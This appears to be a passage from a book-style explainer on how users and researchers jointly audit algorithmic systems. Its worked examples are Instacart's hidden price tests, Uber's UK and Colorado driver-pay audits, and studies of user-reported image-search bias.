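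Li and colleagues conclude that amplification and escalation "seem to be especially critical" for getting a response. Portrait AI, their clearest contrast, had the largest share of evidence and the smallest combined share of amplification and escalation. No celebrity took up the case, few journalists wrote about it, and the developer did little more than add an apology and a promise to fix the problem soon to the app's description. In the other cases, Twitter changed its product, the makers of the ImageNet picture collection removed about 600,000 images, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation into the Apple Card.

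This is suggestive, but four cases can't establish it, and Li and colleagues say that their figures don't identify causes. Many Portrait AI users were just sharing a portrait they liked, so what was called "evidence" in that case often wasn't. The timing also raises doubts about the argument. The regulator announced its investigation on 9 November 2019, but Apple Card tweets peaked on 11 November. In the cropping case, tweets peaked on 21 September, the day the Guardian published its story about the apology. Tweets that linked to news stories counted as amplification, so the researchers were partly measuring people spreading news of a response that had already happened.

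The coding also gave each tweet at most one role, although the Obama and McConnell picture was both a test and a reason for anger. A more cautious reading is that careful testing seldom gets a response unless many people hear about it. A few memorable tests may give the crowd something to spread.

If attention matters this much, some harms are much more likely than others to prompt a shared investigation. Shen and colleagues distinguish problems that a single instance can prove from problems that require a comparison. When Google Photos labelled Black people as "gorillas", one screenshot was enough, because no rate of such labels is acceptable. But no single refusal letter could reveal the gap between women and men at Joan's bank. Her letter is also visually dull, and strangers can't repeat her test without applying for a loan. People assessed by a child-welfare agency's or police force's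 software may not even know it exists.

### Searching alone and in groups

Tweets show what people chose to post, but not how they came to suspect a problem. To study that, DeVos and colleagues interviewed 23 people for about an hour each in late 2020. They asked participants to think aloud while searching Google Images for a librarian, a thug, a wedding, a beautiful woman and one person nagging another. The researchers had picked these searches because they expected skewed results. Participants then tried searches of their own.

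For the next 14 days, participants kept a diary of possible bias in any system they used. Twenty-two of them sent in 160 reports, each with a screenshot and an explanation of who might be harmed. They came across 74 of the problems in ordinary use and found the other 86 by looking for them. The researchers paid $5 a report for up to six reports, so the total is weak evidence of how often people would report such problems unprompted. Only 77 reports described a problem as both harmful and connected with an algorithm.

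Personal experience strongly influenced what people searched for and what they noticed. A participant who described herself as plus-size noticed that a search for "group of people" showed little variety in body size. Another, who wanted to marry her girlfriend and was tired of pictures of straight weddings, searched for "lesbian wedding" from the start. Some ideas came second-hand. One woman tried "gamer" because her partner had talked about how few women play video games, and another tried "maid" because of the film *The Help*.

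This is a good reason to involve many kinds of people, but experience can also mislead. Some participants searched for a term because they expected a bias, saw little or no evidence of it, and still concluded that they had been right. Participants also disagreed about what they saw. One thought the results for "beautiful woman" represented every race, while another saw no variety in skin tone. The volunteers were also not representative of users. Nobody who called themselves "very conservative" expressed interest, and the study had half as many men as women, although the researchers invited every man who filled in the form.

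In early 2021 the researchers held four workshops, in which groups of three to five participants each chose a diary report to investigate. During the earlier phases many people had doubted their own judgement, and one said she had no solid evidence and "it was just a feeling". The groups turned such doubts into answerable questions. In one diary report, a user complained that YouTube kept recommending game-design videos made by or for men. The group wanted to know the user's age and gender, what the user usually searched for, and whether personalised advertising was switched on. Without this information they couldn't tell whether the recommendations showed a general bias or reflected one person's history.

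Other groups questioned where a result had come from. In one diary report, a search for "pretty ear piercings" returned only white women, and one workshop member suspected the pictures came from a jewellery company's advertisement. Discussion could also change the complaint. In its final report, that group described the harm as pressure on women to wear jewellery, a different objection from the lack of racial variety.

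DeVos and colleagues didn't measure whether groups reached more accurate conclusions than individuals, and the workshops often ended with several explanations still open. The groups couldn't question a report's author because the researchers had removed all names. The clearest practical lesson is that a report should record the circumstances as well as the result, and that investigators should be able to ask its author for more information.

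### What later work has changed

Researchers have since built tools for the parts that users found difficult. *WeAudit* (2025) presents a system that lets people examine AI outputs together and send developers their findings in a usable form. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), a study with educators in Hawaiʻi, agrees that lived experience helps people find harms, but leaves open how best to support them. Companies that want users' help often recruit through crowdwork sites, which may not produce the most useful results.

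Personalisation makes shared testing harder. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) argues that existing audits, including those by users, can miss harms that arise from how a person interacts with a personalised AI tool. Twitter's users could all try the same picture, but if a chatbot's answer depends on months of earlier conversation, someone else who types the same question may get a different answer. That difference wouldn't refute the original complaint.

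A wave of similar complaints can also be hard to interpret. In the spring of 2026, many users said that Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code had got worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaints on 14 April, before the company had explained them. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), three separate changes had affected different groups of users at different times. Because the symptoms varied widely, the pattern might have seemed imaginary before these causes were known.

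The first change, on 4 March, reduced how much the tool reasoned by default (The Decoder, *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*). Another, on 26 March, contained a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning after a long pause, so that it seemed "forgetful and repetitive" (company account, quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April. Its explanation came about seven weeks after the first change, according to LeadDev. Users were right that something had changed, but they would have struggled to separate three overlapping causes without the company's release records.

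Yet people can also think a system is getting worse when it hasn't changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and can vote that both are bad. They used only pairs in which neither model had changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share rose from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote, probably because better models had raised everyone's expectations.

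Thousands of people can therefore complain independently and sincerely about a decline that never happened. The study also found that in 2024 voters' overall verdicts grew harsher while their choice of the better answer in a pair showed no trend. So comparing saved answers with new ones, without knowing which is which, gives a user much better evidence of whether the answers have become worse than relying on memory does.

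The biggest change is that complaints can now be grouped without the people who made them having to find one another. In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and pick out 575,000 that described harm from AI. The model then sorted these into 12 categories and 47 narrower types. Some of the types, such as grief when a company discontinues an AI companion, were missing from an expert list the researchers used for comparison.

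This provides an automatic way to keep track of everyone's findings, which Shen and colleagues had found lacking in every case they studied in depth. But the sorting is rough. Two researchers checked 50 of the posts that the model had selected and found that 15 were not about harm from AI. Rowe and colleagues treat the posts as noisy signals of people's experiences and worries, and don't assume that each one is true. They also had to leave out the comments under the posts, because their data included only some of them. This excludes exchanges like the Twitter replies in which people swapped the ties and argued about contrast.

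## What does it add when many people run the same test at once?

Grouping complaints helps only if people have noticed something to complain about. A shopper who sees a dozen eggs for $4.69 on the grocery app Instacart has no reason to be suspicious, because the price looks ordinary and she can't see what anyone else would pay. In September 2025, the US economic think tank Groundwork Collaborative, the US consumer group Consumer Reports and the US nonprofit news organisation More Perfect Union had volunteers look up the same groceries on the app at the same time. At one Safeway store in Washington, DC, the app showed the volunteers five different prices for the eggs, from $3.99 to $4.79.

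Instacart takes grocery orders for pickup or delivery. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software lets retailers experiment with prices, and it wrote on its website that shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment". The investigators therefore had good reason to suspect that prices varied between shoppers, but they needed a fair way to compare what different people saw.

### Why everyone shopped at the same moment

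Suppose Ann sees eggs on Instacart at $3.99 on Monday and Ben sees them at $4.79 on Tuesday. Instacart may be treating the two of them differently, but a sale may also have ended overnight, or Ann and Ben may have chosen different branches, carton sizes, or delivery or pickup options.

Volunteers for the four online tests joined an hour-long video call. Researchers had them all enter the address of one store, which removed differences between branches. Everyone then added the same 18 to 20 items to their carts, matching the brand and box size. At Safeway they chose pickup, and at Target they gave the store's address for delivery, so delivery distance couldn't affect the prices. At the end of the call they took screenshots and left without buying anything. Screenshots don't depend on memory, and the researchers could check them for the wrong store or product.

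Shopping at the same moment was the most useful control. Each of the other steps controls for one known explanation, but shopping simultaneously controls for everything that changes over time for all customers alike, such as sales, stock levels, a rush of orders or an app update. The investigators didn't have to measure these changes or even anticipate them. The women who tested LinkedIn compared one week with another, so any such change could have affected their results.

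A price change during the test is a poor explanation for five prices at once, or for groups of shoppers whose whole baskets matched to the cent. The volunteers took their screenshots at nearly, but not exactly, the same time, so a price could have changed in between. The early screenshots would then show one price and the late ones another.

Differences between shoppers were still a possible cause. For example, the online volunteers lived all over the country, so location might have mattered. To check, the investigators gathered another group in a conference room about a mile from a Safeway in Washington. They could not distinguish this group's results from those of the online tests, so location is an unlikely explanation. The remaining possibilities were the shopper's account, history or device, or a random choice by Instacart's software.

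### 437 shoppers or 193?

Accounts of the investigation give different numbers of volunteers. Lozo (2025), in *Instacart may be jacking up your grocery prices using AI, study shows*, puts it at about 200, while Groundwork Collaborative's *New Report Exposes Instacart's Hidden Price Games* (2025) refers to data from more than 400 shoppers. The numbers differ because, according to the original report, 437 people sent in prices but the investigators used the submissions of only 193, 179 from the online tests and 14 from the conference room. The "four cities" in many accounts are where the stores were: Seattle; Washington, D.C.; Saint Paul, Minnesota; and North Canton, Ohio.

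More than half of the submissions were excluded. Some volunteers had missed items or couldn't manage the screenshots. Others had picked an 18-ounce box of Cheerios instead of the 8.9-ounce one, two boxes of pasta instead of one, or a Target in Minneapolis instead of the one in Saint Paul. Mistakes like these would have looked like price differences, so removing them makes the main finding more reliable. But it also leaves fewer people at each store, which matters for some of the other claims.

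### What the volunteers saw

Instacart showed 74 per cent of the items at more than one price. For those items, the highest price was on average 13 per cent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 per cent. A box of Safeway's own corn flakes, for instance, cost $2.99, $3.49 or $3.69.

Basket totals varied less, because few shoppers got the highest price for every item. The table gives the lowest and highest totals the investigators list for each store.

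| Store | Lowest total | Highest total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeway, Seattle | $114.34 | $123.93 | 8.4% |
| Target, North Canton | $84.43 | $90.47 | 7.2% |
| Target, Saint Paul | $81.24 | $86.78 | 6.8% |
| Safeway, Washington (first store) | $116.40 | $121.60 | 4.5% |
| Safeway, Washington (second store) | $105.08 | $109.80 | 4.5% |

The simple average of these gaps is 6.3 per cent. The investigators report about 7 per cent, perhaps because they gave more weight to stores with more shoppers or included totals they don't list.

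Shoppers fell into groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. Gardner and Gedye (2026) count between four and eight such groups per store in *Same Cart Different Price*, a presentation by two members of the investigating organisations. If Instacart had drawn a separate random price for each shopper and each item, hardly any two baskets would have matched. Its software must therefore have sorted shoppers into a few groups with a price list for each. A list could have low prices for some items and high prices for others. One shopper with the lowest total also had the highest price for peanut butter and carrots.

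Some differences were only in the advertised discount. Every volunteer at one Washington Safeway saw a bottle of ketchup for $4.99, but Instacart showed them different original prices of $5.29, $5.34, $5.39 or $5.59. Nobody shopping alone could have noticed that the original price varied.

The screenshots prove that different shoppers saw different prices, and Instacart has never denied it. They are also good evidence that the practice was common at these five stores. But the investigators chose the items, so the 74 per cent is a share of their shopping list, not of everything Instacart sells. The figure doesn't apply to every store either, because Instacart told the investigators that only ten retail partners were running such tests, though Instacart also tested prices at Target, which said it had no business relationship with the company.

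### How many volunteers it takes to find a hidden price

In Saint Paul, 5 per cent of the shoppers saw the highest total. A lone volunteer would probably have missed it, and even if she had seen it, she wouldn't have known it was unusual.

Suppose an operator shows a variant, such as a higher price, to a share p of its users. As with the clean tries at Joan's bank, n independent volunteers all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one of them meets it is:

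1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a variant is shown to 5 per cent of users, the chance that at least one volunteer sees it is 40 per cent with ten volunteers and 95 per cent with 59. For a variant shown to 1 per cent, reaching 95 per cent takes 299 volunteers. As a rule of thumb, the number needed for a 95 per cent chance is 3 divided by p, where p is the proportion of users shown the variant. This is the earlier rule for clean results, rearranged.

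If the 179 online shoppers were evenly spread over their four stores, about 45 people checked each store and had a 90 per cent chance of finding a 5 per cent variant there. The 14 people in the conference room had a 51 per cent chance. The formula also applies to a follow-up test in November 2025, when 88 volunteers checked two products at 15 retailers and found varying prices at Albertsons, Costco, Kroger and Sprouts. If all 88 checked every retailer, they would almost certainly have found any 5 per cent variant of either product. If they split up, with about six people to a retailer, the chance at each was only 26 per cent. Either way, they would have missed tests on other products, so the retailers where they found nothing may still have been running some.

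Volunteers also need to see more than one price to know that a variant exists. With a rare variant this hardly matters, since somebody will almost always see the usual price. But if half of users see one price and half see another, two volunteers have only a 50 per cent chance of noticing a difference, because they may both see the same price.

The formula fails if the volunteers' chances aren't independent. If the software gives everyone in a city the same price, 20 volunteers from that city are no better than one. Recruiting more people also doesn't help if the operator shows the variant only to customers unlike them. Many of the Instacart volunteers were active members of Consumer Reports, and all of them were comfortable with video calls and screenshots. They could have missed a price shown only to people who struggle with technology.

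### Random or targeted?

About a week after the investigators published their findings on 9 December 2025, Instacart replied that these were short tests in which it assigned customers to groups at random, based on product category and store location, and showed some a slightly higher price than before and others a slightly lower one. The company said that neither it nor its retail partners used personal, demographic or individual behavioural information to set item prices.

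The price groups fit this account, but they would also fit a targeted system. A group's price list could look the same whether its members were Instacart customers chosen at random or people with similar incomes. To distinguish the two, the investigators had to check whether shoppers' traits predicted their prices.

The investigators used volunteers' survey answers to compare average prices by age, race, gender, income and use of Instacart. They then used regression, which estimates the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. The differences were small, and chance could explain them. The analysis of shopping history covered only the Target stores, because the investigators hadn't collected that history in the Safeway tests.

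This result supports Instacart's account but doesn't prove it. A test with 193 people is large enough to find a price variant, because one volunteer can reveal it, but too small to find a modest difference between groups, because chance affects both groups' averages.

Suppose an operator shows a higher price to 25 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men. With fourteen volunteers, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that one or more of them will see the higher price. An auditor would need about 1,100 women and 1,100 men to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting, by the usual statistical standard, that women see it more often. If the gap were half as wide, the auditor would need roughly four times as many people.

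The Instacart test was more sensitive than that to differences in the average cost of a basket. Suppose the total for a $100 basket typically differs from the average by $2.50, which is close to the spread in North Canton. By the same standard, a test of 193 shoppers in two equal groups would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average gap of $1. Income or gender is therefore unlikely to explain most of a 7 per cent difference between baskets. But detecting a gap of 25 cents would take about 3,100 shoppers, and if one group had only 20 members, the test could easily miss a gap of $1.50.

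The survey also couldn't cover everything a company might know about its customers. Gardner and Gedye note that patents held by Instacart and Eversight mention purchase history, age and income. Instacart said that patents use "overly broad language to preserve optionality", and a patent shows only that a company has considered a method. Instacart also told the investigators that consumer brands advertising on its platform "may use behavioral data" to decide on discounts. This is more relevant because the investigators recorded prices after discounts, so the company's denial about item prices doesn't cover everything that could have affected their figures.

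A stronger test would vary the traits deliberately. Each volunteer could shop from two accounts at once, one with years of purchases and one opened that morning. The group would need to be large enough for random price differences to average out. If the older accounts consistently saw higher prices, random assignment couldn't explain it. Instacart's assignment records would show more directly whether the traits affect prices, but outsiders can't see them.

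### The $1,200 estimate

The investigators' most widely repeated figure is that the price differences could cost a household of four about $1,200 a year. They took Instacart's own estimate of what people spend on groceries, $363 per person per month, and applied the average gap between baskets:

$363 × 4 people × 12 months = $17,424

7% of $17,424 ≈ $1,220

Instacart called the claim "statistically indefensible", objecting that the investigators had used one atypical basket and extrapolated from short tests to a whole year. The objection is largely right. The calculation compares a household that always gets the highest prices with one that always gets the lowest, and assumes that both buy all their groceries through Instacart at stores that never stop testing. The original report calls the result a "cost swing" in one place, which is fair, but elsewhere describes it as extra spending.

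If the assignment is random, how much a household gains or loses depends on how often Instacart reassigns it. Take a household that spends the full $17,424 over the year, with weekly basket costs that vary by the same 2.5 per cent as before. If it gets a new random price group every week, cheap and expensive weeks mostly cancel out, and its yearly total will typically be about $60 above or below the average. If it gets a new group every three months, the typical difference is about $220. Nobody outside the company knows how long the assignments lasted.

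Nobody outside Instacart knows whether the average shopper paid more than before. Instacart says most customers see the standard price. Gardner and Gedye reply that 92 per cent "paid more than lowest price", but that figure comes from the Seattle store alone. In North Canton, nearly 63 per cent of shoppers saw one of the two lowest totals, which were 38 cents apart. Both statements can also be true, because the standard price need not be the lowest. At the Seattle store, 62 per cent of shoppers saw Wheat Thins crackers at $4.89, the highest of four prices. If $4.89 was the usual price, the other shoppers were getting a discount. If the usual price was $3.99, most shoppers were paying 23 per cent extra. The investigators had no prices from before the test, so they couldn't tell which was the usual price.

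Shoppers could also lose money in a way that this design can't detect. Instacart has advertised that Eversight's software can raise a grocer's sales by 1 to 3 per cent. If a retailer learned from a test that customers would tolerate $4.89 and then charged everyone that price, all the volunteers would see the same price and the audit would find no difference. Because the volunteers shop at the same moment, comparing their prices can't reveal changes that affect all customers alike, including a general price rise. To measure a household's losses, an auditor would need its bills over many months, much as gig workers have pooled their records to study their pay.

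### What happened afterwards

On 22 December 2025, 13 days after the investigators published their findings, Instacart announced that it would immediately stop supporting tests of item prices. It had offered the tests to retailers since 2023 and declined to say how many customers they had affected, according to Fortune's *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025). The Target tests had ended earlier. Retailers and brands may still test promotions and discounts, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, so two shoppers could still pay different amounts for the same item.

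Consumer Reports also describes the official response. Reuters reported on 17 December that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Instacart's pricing technology, but the agency wouldn't confirm this. The next day Instacart agreed to refund customers $60 million in a settlement about delivery fees and subscriptions, not the price tests. On 8 January 2026, New York's attorney general demanded information from the company under a state law that requires businesses to disclose when they use personal data to set prices.

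In March, the House Oversight Committee's *Letter to Instacart* (2026) asked for documents about the company's pricing software and its use of customer data. The letter is about "surveillance pricing", which it defines as using a profile of each customer to set individual prices, and it cites the volunteers' finding of 23 per cent price differences. But the volunteers didn't show that Instacart had used anyone's profile to produce those differences.

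The FTC then turned to personalised pricing in general. In August it proposed an enforcement policy warning companies that using personal data about what a customer will pay to set prices could break the law (CBS News, *FTC says "personalized pricing" based on consumer data could violate the law*). On 28 October it ordered nine companies, including Instacart, Target and Walmart, to explain how they set prices. Some must also disclose the "inputs, tools and procedures" they use to adjust prices and pay for individual customers and workers (Smalley, 2026, *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay*).

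The orders are part of a study and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). Each company has 45 days to reply after receiving its order, so the earliest deadline is in mid-December 2026.

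## What do people's own records reveal once they are pooled?

The Instacart volunteers recorded what the app charged them during a single hour. To find out whether a system has cost people money over several years, investigators need records that go back that far. Few people keep such records, but the system's operator usually does, and in much of Europe people can demand a copy.

Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, used this right to study how Uber pays its UK drivers. The University of Oxford researchers worked for two years with Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers. They pooled the records of 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

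Uber used to charge UK passengers by distance and time, and it kept a fixed share of each fare, first 20 per cent and later 25. In early 2023 it introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, and by that summer it had extended the system to the rest of the country. Uber's software now sets the passenger's price and the driver's pay separately, so the company's share (the "take rate") varies from trip to trip. Drivers also stopped seeing what the passenger had paid, and Uber forbids them to ask, so they could no longer work out Uber's share on their own trips.

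### From an access request to a dataset

Article 15 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The Right of Access* explains. The UK kept this right in the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* after leaving the EU. Under the EU rules, an organisation has one month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex, according to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Right of access* (2025).

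Each driver signed an affidavit allowing Worker Info Exchange to request and receive the data. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver, about 35 of them tables from different parts of its systems. Much of the data was unintelligible at first. The researchers used Uber's guidance, the drivers' weekly earnings reports and conversations with drivers to work out what the columns meant, then wrote a program to clean and join the tables.

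Fares were hard to match to drivers' pay because Uber listed trips in one table and payments in another, with no trip number to connect them, so the researchers matched them by time. If one table shows a £20 fare for a trip at 18:42 and the other shows a £14.20 payment to the driver at the same time, Uber's cut was £5.80, or 29 per cent.

Records like these can show where somebody was working over nearly a decade, so the first stage of cleaning took place in Worker Info Exchange's office, on a dedicated laptop that only a senior member of staff could use. Before the researchers received data for the full audit, another program deleted names and email addresses and replaced Uber's driver number with a scrambled code. The code stayed the same for each driver, so the researchers could follow each one from year to year without knowing who they were. Worker Info Exchange could still identify the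 drivers, which made the data pseudonymous rather than anonymous.

Unlike a screenshot, a file obtained in this way comes from the operator's own systems and can cover the period before anyone suspected a problem. But the auditor depends on the operator to send complete and accurate files. *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2025), a study of the copies of their data that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube give users, describes itself as one of the first to test whether such copies are comprehensible and reliable. Getting the files can also be slow. Binns and colleagues report that requests often required complaints to regulators and help from lawyers, and they advise researchers to work with a specialist organisation.

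The EU may narrow the right of access. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting organisations refuse, or charge for, requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. An operator could try to use that wording against drivers who want to study their pay. Verfassungsblog (2025) criticised the change because journalists, researchers and unionised workers use access requests to uncover unlawful practices. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports that a European Trade Union Institute study concluded the Commission's plans would weaken workers' data rights. The final text is still open, as EU governments agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

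### How drivers' suspicions became measures

A few months after dynamic pricing began, a researcher and an organiser showed 15 drivers graphs of work data and asked what they wanted to know. Many suspected that Uber took more than the 25 per cent it claimed. One had asked a passenger what she paid and found that he got £32 of her £64. To find out how often Uber took that much, the researchers calculated its cut across all the trips they could match.

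Drivers also said they were waiting longer for jobs, and several blamed a recruitment drive that had put too many cars on the road. The researchers therefore measured how much of their time drivers spent waiting, travelling to a passenger and carrying one.

The researchers calculated drivers' hourly pay in two ways, with and without the time spent waiting for jobs. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court upheld an employment tribunal's view that drivers are working whenever they are logged in and available, but Uber pays them only from when they accept a job until they drop the passenger off. Drivers at the session called the line on the graph that included waiting time "the real line".

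Some drivers thought the software punished them for turning down jobs, so the researchers also compared hourly pay with the share of offers each driver accepted. An analyst working only from Uber's files might not have thought to make that comparison, or might have accepted the company's definition of an hour's work.

### An unchanged average and a bigger cut

After the change, Uber's mean cut was still 25 per cent, but its median cut had risen to 29 per cent. Uber kept more than half the fare on some trips and lost money on others because it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid.

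Uber's mean share of fares can stay the same while most drivers lose. In an invented example, five drivers make one trip each, and every passenger pays £20. Uber takes 29 per cent of four fares and 9 per cent of the fifth, a mean of 25 per cent.

mean cut = (29 + 29 + 29 + 29 + 9) ÷ 5 = 25%

median cut = 29%

Uber collects £25 out of £100, the same as under the old fixed rate, so it can truthfully say that its average cut hasn't changed. But four of the five drivers are also right that Uber is taking more from them, because each now gives up £5.80 instead of £5. The fifth driver gives up only £1.80, and her gain of £3.20 equals the other four's combined loss.

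A driver who made all five trips would have lost nothing overall, but in the real data the good trips weren't spread evenly among drivers. Only 46 per cent of drivers kept an average share of 75 per cent or more, so Uber's average cut had risen above 25 per cent for most drivers.

There is also more than one way to calculate an average. Suppose the four passengers whose drivers lost out paid £30 each and the other passenger paid £10. The mean of the five percentages would still be 25, but Uber would collect £35.70 out of £130, or 27.5 per cent. This matters because Binns and colleagues found that Uber took a higher percentage of more expensive fares.

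They also calculated how much Uber kept from each hour a driver spent on a trip, after paying the driver but before its other costs. This rose by 38 per cent, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. Inflation may explain some of the increase, since they mention no adjustment for it in these figures.

### Where the hourly pay went

When waiting time is counted, drivers' average pay fell from £22.20 an hour in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, a drop of 14 per cent after inflation. By Uber's definition of working time, it fell only 3 per cent, from £37.01 to £35.91. These figures are before drivers' own costs, such as fuel and insurance.

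Dividing each year's first figure by its second suggests that Uber paid for roughly 60 per cent of logged-in time before the change and 53 per cent after. Most of the fall in hourly pay therefore came from longer waits rather than lower pay while driving. This fits the drivers' complaint about waiting, but it also makes it harder to blame the pricing software, because a recruitment drive could have lengthened the waits by itself.

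These averages cover different people in different years, and drivers who joined after dynamic pricing began earned more than existing drivers. To remove that effect, the researchers looked at the 114 drivers with records for every month from a year before the change to a year after. Of these, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more. The group's average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a bigger drop than the one across all drivers, which makes sense only if these two figures, unlike the earlier ones, are not adjusted for inflation.

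The researchers looked for reasons why 21 drivers had done better. These drivers did not differ clearly from the others in hours worked or years of experience. They tended to accept more of the jobs they were offered, and Uber's cut on their trips was more often around 24 per cent. Both differences were small, and accepting more jobs may not be why they earned more.

The evidence that pay became less predictable is weaker. The researchers trained statistical models to predict a trip's pay from more than 60 details, such as distance and time of day, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, while one trained on 2022 trips scored an absurdly low −54 on 2023 trips.

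Binns and colleagues conclude that what drivers learned under the old system may no longer help them, but a model trained on trips from 2019 scored 0.83 on trips from 2024, almost as well as one trained on trips from 2023. That shouldn't have happened if the old patterns had become useless. The 2022 data may be part of the problem, since Uber changed its records that year.

### How far the findings reach

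The audit covered 258 of the UK's roughly 100,000 Uber drivers. How they were recruited is a bigger problem than the size of the sample. A random sample of 258 would give percentages accurate to within about six points, but these drivers volunteered through an organisation that campaigns for gig workers. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that the volunteers may have been more likely to have had problems with Uber. The audit also used only files received from October 2023 onwards, when drivers whose pay had just fallen had a good reason to sign up.

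The volunteers were younger than drivers in general. In the sample, 58 per cent were under 40, compared with 52 per cent in a 2019 study that used Uber's own records and 32 per cent of all London's private-hire drivers. The researchers describe their sample as "slightly younger", which is fair when compared with the 2019 study but understates the difference from London's private-hire drivers as a whole.

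Another limitation is that the group of 114 leaves out drivers who gave up within a year of the change. They may have lost the most, so their absence could skew the results in the opposite direction.

The fare data also has a gap. In February 2022, the field that had held the passenger's fare began to hold something else, and the commission charges disappeared from the payments table. The fare field returned to its old meaning in February 2023, as drivers and customers confirmed. The missing year came just before dynamic pricing, so the researchers couldn't measure Uber's cut immediately before the change. They compared the new figures with the earlier system's fixed 25 per cent cut instead.

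Even with perfect records, a before-and-after comparison would not isolate the cause, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers all changed over the same period. Binns and colleagues reasonably attribute the new variation in Uber's cut to dynamic pricing, since the cut had previously been fixed. They don't claim to have shown that dynamic pricing caused the lower pay or the longer waits.

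In the BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline*, Uber said that some of the claims were "totally false" and that it did "not recognise the figures". It also said that the average percentage it kept had been stable for several years but could vary between weeks and between drivers. That is compatible with the audit, which found the same stable mean. However, Uber's weekly figure measures something slightly different, because the company subtracts passenger discounts and outside charges from its cut and the researchers didn't.

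Uber added that its UK drivers had earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up on the year before, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). A higher total doesn't contradict lower hourly pay, because there may have been more drivers or they may have worked longer hours.

Worker Info Exchange went further than the audit, estimating that UK drivers had lost $1.6 billion in a year, TaxiPoint reports. The estimate assumes that Uber's worldwide rise in commission from 20 to 30 per cent also applied in Britain, but the audit found no rise in the mean cut in the UK. The organisation has since started a collective action against Uber in Amsterdam and commissioned a separate estimate of drivers' losses for the case from UK and Dutch data, according to Richardson's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026). Uber "categorically" rejects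 the allegations in a statement carried in French by Noovo Info's *Uber visé par une action collective de chauffeurs à échelle européenne* (2026).

### FairFare and the Colorado law

*FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a web tool that measured Uber's cut without access requests. The researchers built it with a Colorado union that was preparing to campaign for an industry transparency law. Their first idea was to put a code in each car that passengers could scan to enter what they had paid. Union members objected that a passenger might complain and Uber might then remove the driver from the app.

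The researchers used Argyle, a commercial service that retrieves people's pay records. When a driver logs in to their Uber account through FairFare, Argyle collects their full trip history, including what passengers paid. To check the data, one researcher ordered rides from a colleague who drove for Uber, and Argyle's amounts matched what both saw in the app. FairFare covered only Uber because Argyle's records from its competitor Lyft didn't include passengers' prices.

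This is much easier for a driver than an access request, but the driver has to trust another company with the data. FairFare stores names and contact details separately from trip records, and drivers can have their data deleted. Organisers said some drivers were still too wary to sign up.

Over 18 months the union recruited 45 drivers, whose records covered 76,625 rides going back to 2017. On average a passenger paid $24.71 and Uber's fee was $7.44, or 30 per cent. This figure isn't comparable with the 25 per cent in the UK, because FairFare removed every ride on which Uber made a loss. If Uber takes 29 per cent of the fare on each of four trips and loses 11 per cent on a fifth, its mean cut is 21 per cent, but leaving out the fifth trip raises the mean to 29 per cent.

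Uber's cut also changed greatly over time, from a peak of about 44 per cent around 2021 and 2022 to about 24 per cent in 2024. Drivers who answered a survey in the tool guessed that Uber was taking 55 per cent of their fares and thought 21 per cent would be fair. It was actually taking 33 per cent from them. The pooled records therefore supported their complaint that Uber took more than they considered fair, but showed that they had greatly overestimated how much it took.

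FairFare's 76,625 rides describe these 45 drivers' work in great detail but are much weaker evidence about other drivers. If researchers picked 45 drivers at random and found that Uber's average cut was above 30 per cent for about half of them, the true proportion among all drivers could be between about 35 and 65 per cent. Another million rides by the same people wouldn't narrow that range. A driver's trips tend to resemble one another because she keeps to similar hours and areas, so researchers would need records from more drivers to learn how much drivers differ.

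People who drive a lot also dominate an average taken over trips. If one full-time driver has 10,000 trips and an average cut of 35 per cent, and nine occasional drivers have 100 trips each and a cut of 25 per cent, the average over trips is 34 per cent, although nine of the ten drivers lose only 25 per cent. The average over drivers is 26 per cent. A campaigner who wants to say what happens to "the average driver" needs the second figure, because the first describes the typical trip. Likewise, the Oxford audit's finding about lower hourly pay comes from 114 people, however many trips they made.

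Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 24-75 on 5 June 2024. Since February 2025, it has required companies such as Uber and Lyft to show drivers, after each trip, what the passenger paid and what the driver received. It also requires them to send data to the state twice a year, according to Princeton CITP's *Building on Colorado's Success*. Drivers can now calculate the company's share of each fare, though the law doesn't limit it. A later bill that would have regulated fares failed in a state Senate committee by six votes to three (TSS Colorado, *Legislators again look to boost rideshare safety*).

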